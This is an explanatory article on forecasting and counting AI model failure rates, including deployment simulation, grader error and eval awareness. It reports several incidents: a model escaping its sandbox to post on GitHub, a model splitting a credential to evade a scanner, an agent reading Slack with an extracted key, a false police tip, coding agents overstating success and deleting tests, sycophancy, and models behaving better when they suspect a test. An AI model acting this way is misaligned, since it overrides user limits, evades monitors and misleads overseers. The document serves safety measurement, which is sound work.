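Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. In one pattern, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. The researchers assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern and give a partial argument for it based on how language models improve with training.

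Suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces a line on which the score rises by 0.5 each time the share becomes ten times smaller. The table shows these invented results.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score (ψ) | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
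| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

The riskiest query in the test fails about once in 90 attempts, so a developer who tried each query once would probably see no failures. But the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail almost once in five attempts.

The riskiest query matters most if one reliable way of misusing the model could spread, but estimating the total number of failures requires the whole distribution. To forecast the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing an elicitation probability for each query. They use the measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for those riskier than the test could show. They then multiply the chances of a safe answer and subtract the product from one. Adding the drawn probabilities instead would give the expected number of failures.

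### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not refuse such work wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

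For comparison, the team used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so predicts the extremes from average behaviour. The table gives average errors as ratios, so a tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What the team forecast | Test queries | Queries after release | Error of line method | Error of log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
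| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | Not fixed | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The line method was much better, but its errors were still large. A forecast that was off by a factor of 19 could put the running example's 10 failures a day at 190 a day or at one every two days. A few very bad forecasts account for much of the average error. For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the others must have missed by far more. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 cut the line method's average error for the riskiest query to about a fifth, while the log-normal method barely improved.

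The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The line method underestimated the riskiest query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the line method overestimates more often than it underestimates. In a separate experiment on automated attacks, its forecasts were also slightly too high on average, and the overestimate was larger for longer-range forecasts.

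Calculating the probability of one exact answer misses every other wording of the same information. The team therefore ran a smaller, more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by about 17 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, on average. The approximately straight lines appeared in many cases, but not all.

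In another experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They then tested how the same model, following these instructions, answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal method. When no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was therefore smaller when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions also may not match what it does in open-ended work.

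### How far a forecast can reach

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore support a forecast for about 1 million, which is only 1% of a day's conversations in the running example. The developer would need 100,000 test queries to cover a full day and more than 36 million to cover a year. The researchers expect the line to continue much further, but they didn't test this because generating millions or billions of queries was too expensive.

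Forecasting requires less extrapolation if the failure can occur only in a particular kind of conversation. If the assistant receives 1,000 restricted questions a day, it receives 365,000 a year. A test of 1,000 realistic restricted questions would be enough to forecast a year's failures without extrapolating beyond the range the researchers checked.

The estimate also depends on later queries resembling the test queries. The experiments drew both from the same pool, but real attackers try a new approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Either change could make the failure rate jump without any sign of it in the test.

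The line is based on only ten queries, so one unusual query can tilt it. It also can't reveal a failure that gives no warning. Suppose a rare phrase, found in 1 of every million queries, always makes the model fail, and no other query comes close to failing. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no sign of the problem. Other forecasts of this type have a similar problem, including work by Kazdan and colleagues on predicting a model's success over many attempts. Broadwater chose a simpler method partly to avoid assumptions about behaviour beyond the data.

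### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

All these methods require someone or something to decide whether an answer is a failure. People can't read 30 million conversations, so developers usually have another model grade them. Even if this grader wrongly flags only 1 in every 10,000 harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example, compared with 10 real failures. A developer who trusted the flags would estimate a failure rate about a thousand times too high.

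Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't solve the problem. A test of 30 million conversations would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 55 from one test to the next, so three real failures couldn't be distinguished from that variation. A grader's false alarm rate therefore limits how low a failure rate automatic grading alone can measure.

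People can get below the floor by checking the flagged conversations. At five minutes each, 3,000 flags would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time reviewer. Checking every flag in live traffic would take more than 100 reviewers working eight hours a day. A second automatic grader could reduce the work. If it also wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, both would wrongly flag the same conversation only about once a day. But the two graders might make the same mistakes, such as flagging a crime novel or correct medical advice that sounds dangerous.

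Checking flagged conversations doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. If a grader catches only half of all failures, a test of m conversations with no flags gives an upper bound of 6/m instead of 3/m, so the developer needs 60 million conversations with no flags to support a bound of 1 in 10 million. To estimate how many failures a grader misses, a developer can test it on known failures. If it catches all 100 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate, as long as the known failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

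The same rule applies to the grader in the repeated-sampling study. Broadwater checked 100 of its decisions by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the grader could still be wrong in about 3% of cases. The 1.3% rate of harmful answers measured for GPT-OSS could therefore be largely grading mistakes, but Gemma's 5.4% is too high to be explained that way.

Jones and colleagues avoid the floor by calculating the probability of an exact answer, which nobody has to grade. This works for a specific piece of forbidden information, but less well for the serious failures in the running example, because harmful medical advice can take too many forms to list and may harm only a particular patient.

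The table compares the methods by the rates they can measure and the assumptions they need.

| Method | Failure rates it suits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test and rule of three | Down to about 3 divided by the number of test conversations | Test conversations are independent and resemble real ones, and the grader misses no failures |
| Repeated sampling of fixed prompts | About 3% or higher for each prompt with 100 attempts, or 0.3% with 1,000 | The prompts represent the queries of interest, and attempts are independent |
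| Line fitted to the ten riskiest queries | Failures too rare for the test to show, in deployments up to about 1,000 times its size | The line stays straight, the kinds of queries don't change, and the developer can measure elicitation probabilities |
| Automatic grading with human checks of every flag | Below the grader's false alarm rate, if the test is large enough | The grader flags nearly all real failures, and reviewers judge them correctly |

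## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations

A test can predict how often a model will fail in use only if the test conversations resemble real ones. A developer with a popular assistant has millions of real conversations between users and the model it is about to replace. In deployment simulation, the developer replays some of them with the new model and counts the failures. After release, it can check the forecast against the failures counted in real use.

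### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on ChatGPT. They work at OpenAI and divide the process into five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
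2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions checks every reply for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Exposure is counted in replies rather than conversations. The forecast is already a rate for ordinary traffic, whereas a score on deliberately difficult prompts has to be converted into one somehow.

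The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without having seen the results, although GPT-5.4 had already been in use for weeks.

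The audit in step 3 had one new kind of failure to find, GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have exposed this before release. The result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the failure was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of failure. They had designed the audit to catch any that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. If the assistant in the running example gave one reply per conversation, a failure just below that limit could still happen almost 3,000 times a day.

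### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI usually bases this forecast on a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with simulation on harmful content, counting only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

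Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for simulation and 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where no model failed the test, so the test could not show any change. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows: simulation predicted the correct direction in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones in most cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because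 some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that can tell common failures from rare ones will produce a high correlation.

A harder test is whether simulation predicts failure rates better than assuming they won't change. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

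| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what the model's reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

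Simulation correctly predicted that the rate of invented tool results would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But many of the other rates hardly changed, and for those the simulation's errors were larger than the change itself. Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine.

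The evidence that simulation forecasts better than difficult prompts is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The revised forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but by less once the team corrected a mistake in how it had calculated the rival estimates. Simulation still did better on six of nine kinds of harmful content. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

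Eight of the 11 forecasts for harmful content were too low, so the errors did not fully cancel out in the total. The forecasts added up to about 222 flags per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 in real use. A developer relying on that total would have expected roughly 30% too few flags.

The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so failures it can't recognise are missing from both.

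### A 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the failure became three times as common.

Sampling error can't explain this underestimate. The study had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay. If the forecast used all of them, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean three or four flagged replies, while the true rate should have produced about 70.

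To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared these replays with the earlier ones, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure how much the traffic had changed.

Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this. If the team is right, an error this large should be less likely next time, but confirming that would require checking another forecast against real outcomes.

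Suppose the company in the running example had relied on this forecast. It releases a model only if it expects fewer than 10,000 cases of calculator hacking a day, and its assistant gives one reply in each of 100 million daily conversations.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate per 100,000 replies | Cases a day | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the old model's rate | 11.0 | 11,000 | No |
| Simulation | 1.7 | 1,700 | Yes |
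| Rate found after release | 35.2 | 35,200 | No |

The company would release a model whose failure rate is more than three times its limit. The crude assumption that the rate would stay the same would have prevented the release, but only because the old rate happens to be just above the limit.

It could protect itself by allowing for a 21-fold error in every forecast, but then it would have to reject any model forecast to cause more than about 480 cases a day. Since half of all forecasts are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, it would often hold back models that were well within the limit.

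Repeating the measurement soon after release takes less effort. A sample of 100,000 replies from the first day would contain about 35 cases instead of the one or two the company expected, and it could withdraw the model or fix the problem that week. The study measured GPT-5.4 from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release. If the company waited until the twenty-first day, about 740,000 cases would have occurred, compared with the 36,000 it had expected.

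This remedy works because calculator hacking is common and does little harm. If the company made the same mistake about serious failures, it would expect 10 a day and get 210, or almost 1,500 in the first week. Even at the higher rate, a sample of 100,000 replies would have about an 81% chance of containing no serious failures.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

Models can often detect when they are being tested. If they behave differently in tests, the measured failure rate will be wrong however many prompts the developer uses. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem.

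Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records in every group of ordinary tests. The model relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain such clues only when a real user supplied them. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

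The researchers also measured how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception or cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

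Safety tests can also overestimate how often models fail in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models acted when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Models did much better when they were correctly told what the test measured, and much worse when the description was wrong. For example, a model that thinks a test of whether it respects access limits is a test of persistence might try harder to get around the limits.

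A developer therefore can't correct a failure rate measured in testing by, say, doubling it. The size and even the direction of the error depend on what each model infers about the test's purpose. Replays avoid much of this problem, provided the new model can't tell them from real use.

### Agents and the Astra system card

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. Replaying an agent's task is harder because it may involve hundreds of actions, each of which depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. If an unreleased model were allowed to act on the live systems, it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

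Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. When the new agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given. The researchers supplied it with the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They used roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent.

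The researchers tested the simulator's realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asking which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the added information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since used the method in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which reports a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor graded the severity of each misaligned action from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and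 it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra's rate is about 1 in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company's agents would take about 630 severe actions a day if they handled a million similar tasks daily. But OpenAI advises against using the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where the tasks are different, and presents them mainly as a comparison between the two models. The method's final step is to check the forecast against the model's behaviour after release, but the changes OpenAI logged on the card through September 29 don't include that check for Astra.

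Astra's replays were also less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra's habits rather than flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, though a model can suspect one without writing it down.

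*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its AI customer-service agents in simulated conversations before releasing them to customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. Tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses instead. The bank uses these tests to find faults and choose between versions, but still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

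Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, effectively carried out step 5 without a forecast. Zhang and colleagues at the nonprofit Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own work. They found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. These rates are about 30 times Astra's, but the two studies differ in the agents, the unit of exposure and the definition of a severe case, so the ratio is weak evidence of which agents are safer.

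### Forecasts without private data

Only the developer has access to recent conversations with its assistant. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used the results to predict which of two models would fail less often in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose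 from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Replaying old chats even brought out new faults. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 hacked its calculator about as often in WildChat replays as in real use. But the forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

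Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had ranked 11 of those models with their own auditing tool, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model as the grader, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second grader produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

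An outside auditor who estimates from public chats that a failure happens in roughly 10 of every 100,000 replies could therefore treat anything from 3 to 30 as plausible. But these results don't show that WildChat predicts failure rates as well for other companies' products, because its chats came from users of OpenAI's models and only OpenAI has checked the predictions against real use.

### Conversations that a replay leaves out

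Even OpenAI's private data covered only part of its traffic. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. If the excluded conversations made up 30% of the total and failed twice as often as the rest, the true average failure rate would be 1.3 times the forecast. The study doesn't show whether they fail more or less often, but people may well choose temporary chats for the questions they consider most sensitive.

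The method also replaces just one reply. Everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model, so a simulation can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long exchange. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may not hold for agents, whose mistakes can build on one another. In an article on long-running models, OpenAI recommends tests that match real tasks in both length and variety.

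Past conversations can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one couldn't, the replayed conversations won't include requests to move money. The forecasts worked for a series of similar models released a few months apart, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that they would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. Traffic also shifts while a model is in use. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the product's instructions may have caused some of this variation.

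These forecasts still can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the running example, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day, assuming one reply per conversation. The serious failures in the example are 50 times rarer, so a simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose all the serious failures in the running example occur in conversations about medicine doses, which make up 1 in 1,000 conversations. The failure rate among these is 1 in 10,000, so replaying 1 million of them would produce about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate for all traffic. The developer would have to know in advance which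 conversations are dangerous, and the estimate would miss any serious failures in other conversations.

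## Turning a rate into a total

A developer can estimate the number of failures by multiplying the forecast failure rate by the traffic. The result is wrong if the rate and the traffic are in different units, and it may not show whether the failures come steadily or all at once. It also includes many failures that hurt nobody.

### Messages, users and tasks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much a rate can depend on the unit of exposure, though it measures users' distress, not system failures. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages contained such signs. A reader who saw only the message rate might think the problem was seven times smaller.

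The flagged messages were also concentrated among relatively few users. In mid-2025 the average weekly user sent about 25 messages a week, so if flagged messages had been spread at random, about 0.25% of users would have sent at least one. The actual share was 0.07%, which works out to an average of three or four flagged messages for each of those users.

For agents, using a failure rate per task instead of per step can change the estimated total a hundredfold. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 10 million steps. A 10-step task would then fail once in a million times, and a 1,000-step task once in 10,000. A company that handles a million tasks a day would average one failure a day if the tasks were short and 100 if they were long. If it measured the rate per task on short tasks and multiplied that rate by the number of long tasks, its estimate would be 100 times too low.

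Even that calculation assumes every step is equally risky. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this, based on employees' use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model tried to improve the training of a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, but the public project called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the failure.

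In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect the credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so an evaluator who counted bad steps might miss a failure that a count of bad tasks would include.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which makes late steps riskier than early ones. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. For long runs, a failure rate per task is safer to use than a rate per step, provided the test tasks are as long as the real ones.

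### Same average, different outcomes

Clustered failures can be much harder to notice than independent ones, even when the expected count is the same. The 10 serious failures a day in the running example could occur independently. They could also be the average result of a fault that causes 1,000 serious failures on 1 day in 100, with none on the other days.

| | Independent failures | Failures clustered by day |
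|---|---|---|
| Expected count per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one on a given day | 99.995% | 1% |
| Chance of none in the first 30 days | practically zero | 74% |
| Failures in a typical year | 3,650, give or take 60 | 3,650, give or take 1,900 |

A developer who watched the second assistant closely for a month would probably see nothing wrong. The average would be correct but almost useless for predicting the number of failures on any particular day.

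Failures can also cluster by user. If the year's 3,650 failures fall at random on 10 million users, nearly every one affects a different person. If they instead all fall on people who manage the same chronic illness with the assistant's help, and each of them experiences 10 failures, only 365 people are affected. Averaged over all users, the yearly chance of experiencing a failure drops from about 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 27,000, but for those 365 people it is 100%. A single failure can also hurt many people, for example if an agent sends the wrong dose to 200 patients.

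A failure rate can be a poor basis for estimating a total when the failures share a cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during testing. The search found four, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts. All four came from evaluations built by one outside partner. The models were told that the test environment was offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Multiplying 1 in 120 million by the number of transcripts next year would predict very little, because the number of similar cases depends mostly on how many test environments have the same fault.

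### The GPT-4o update

One faulty update can affect a whole product at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model more flattering. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

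OpenAI's update had passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the model's eagerness to please, and it gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts. A larger trial would probably have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the problem, because users enjoyed the flattery.

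OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account contains no count of harmful replies. If GPT-4o wrote 500 million replies a day for four days, and 1 in 10,000 did real harm, one decision led to 200,000 harmful replies. The daily volume and the harm rate are both guesses.

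For faults like this, exposure is best counted in updates. OpenAI had released five major updates of this type to GPT-4o in about a year. If a developer released five in a row without trouble, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one goes wrong would still be 45%, even if the five had been used in billions of conversations. (With so few trials, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), replaces the rule of three.) OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and committed to blocking future releases over behaviour and personality problems.

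### How long a fault runs

The damage from a fault also depends on how quickly the developer finds it:

extra failures = (faulty rate − usual rate) × interactions per day × days until the fix

OpenAI recognised the flattery in about three days, partly because users gave feedback on it. Rarer failures can go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

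In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone who matched the description near the scene. It had been told not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but not to avoid forms in general. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that this happened on July 18, that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and that the police heard about it on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

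The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, so the delay did little harm. The same delay would do far more harm in a popular product. If a fault raised the running example's serious failures from 10 a day to 100, fixing it after two days would limit the extra failures to 180, while fixing it after 72 days would allow 6,480, more than the assistant normally causes in a year.

The delay depends heavily on what share of failures is reported to the developer. Suppose the developer starts an investigation after three reports in a period that would normally bring 0.3. If 1 serious failure in 100 leads to a report, the third report arrives after about three days and 270 extra failures. If only 1 in 1,000 does, it arrives after about 30 days and 2,700 extra failures. A developer can therefore reduce the total by making failures easier to report, even without changing the model.

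A quick response can't always undo a failure. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post its long-running model had made, but other people working on the same project had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### From failure to injury

A dangerous answer injures someone only if the safeguards miss it, the user acts on it, and the action does damage. Each step multiplies the count by a share:

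expected injuries = expected failures × share that safeguards miss × share of those that users act on × share of those that cause injury

Suppose a model writes 100 dangerous answers, each of which would injure a person who followed it. If safeguards stop 90 and users reject half of the rest, five people are injured. If safeguards stop only 80, ten people are injured. Reducing the safeguards' effectiveness from 90% to 80% therefore doubles the number of injuries, even though the drop may sound small.

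The developer also can't separately measure the share of dangerous answers that get past an automated filter and the share that get past users, then multiply the two. A confident, plausible answer is more likely to get past both, so users may reject a much smaller share of the answers the filter misses than of dangerous answers in general.

Real safeguards can fail at any stage. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that a system meant to bring in a parent did not do so. In the Philadelphia case, the police site's spam handling stopped the false tip. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so relying on that to happen again would be risky.

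A single total of injuries counts a death the same as a mild rash, so each level of severity needs its own total. If 1 injury in 100 is fatal, for example, 1,000 injuries include about 10 deaths, which the single total would not show.

### Two measurements from real use

OpenAI's figures on distress show how much more than a published rate is needed to count harm. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It called such conversations "extremely rare" and gave only percentages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave the totals. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, and the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania is 560,000.

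If the 2025 shares still held for today's 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. That is a large assumption, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. The categories also overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice.

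Multiplying the weekly number by 52 doesn't give a reliable yearly total, because the same person may be counted in more than one week. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week.

These are all counts of people in distress. Turning them into counts of failures requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly, but for real traffic OpenAI published only relative changes, such as an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its standards. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the remaining 9% cannot simply be applied to 1.2 million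 people to get 108,000 bad experiences a week. What counts as a bad reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

In 2026, Transluce independently tested the replies of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The tests measure how models respond, not how many users are distressed. The results can't be used to calculate the missing total because the simulated conversations are not a random sample of real ones.

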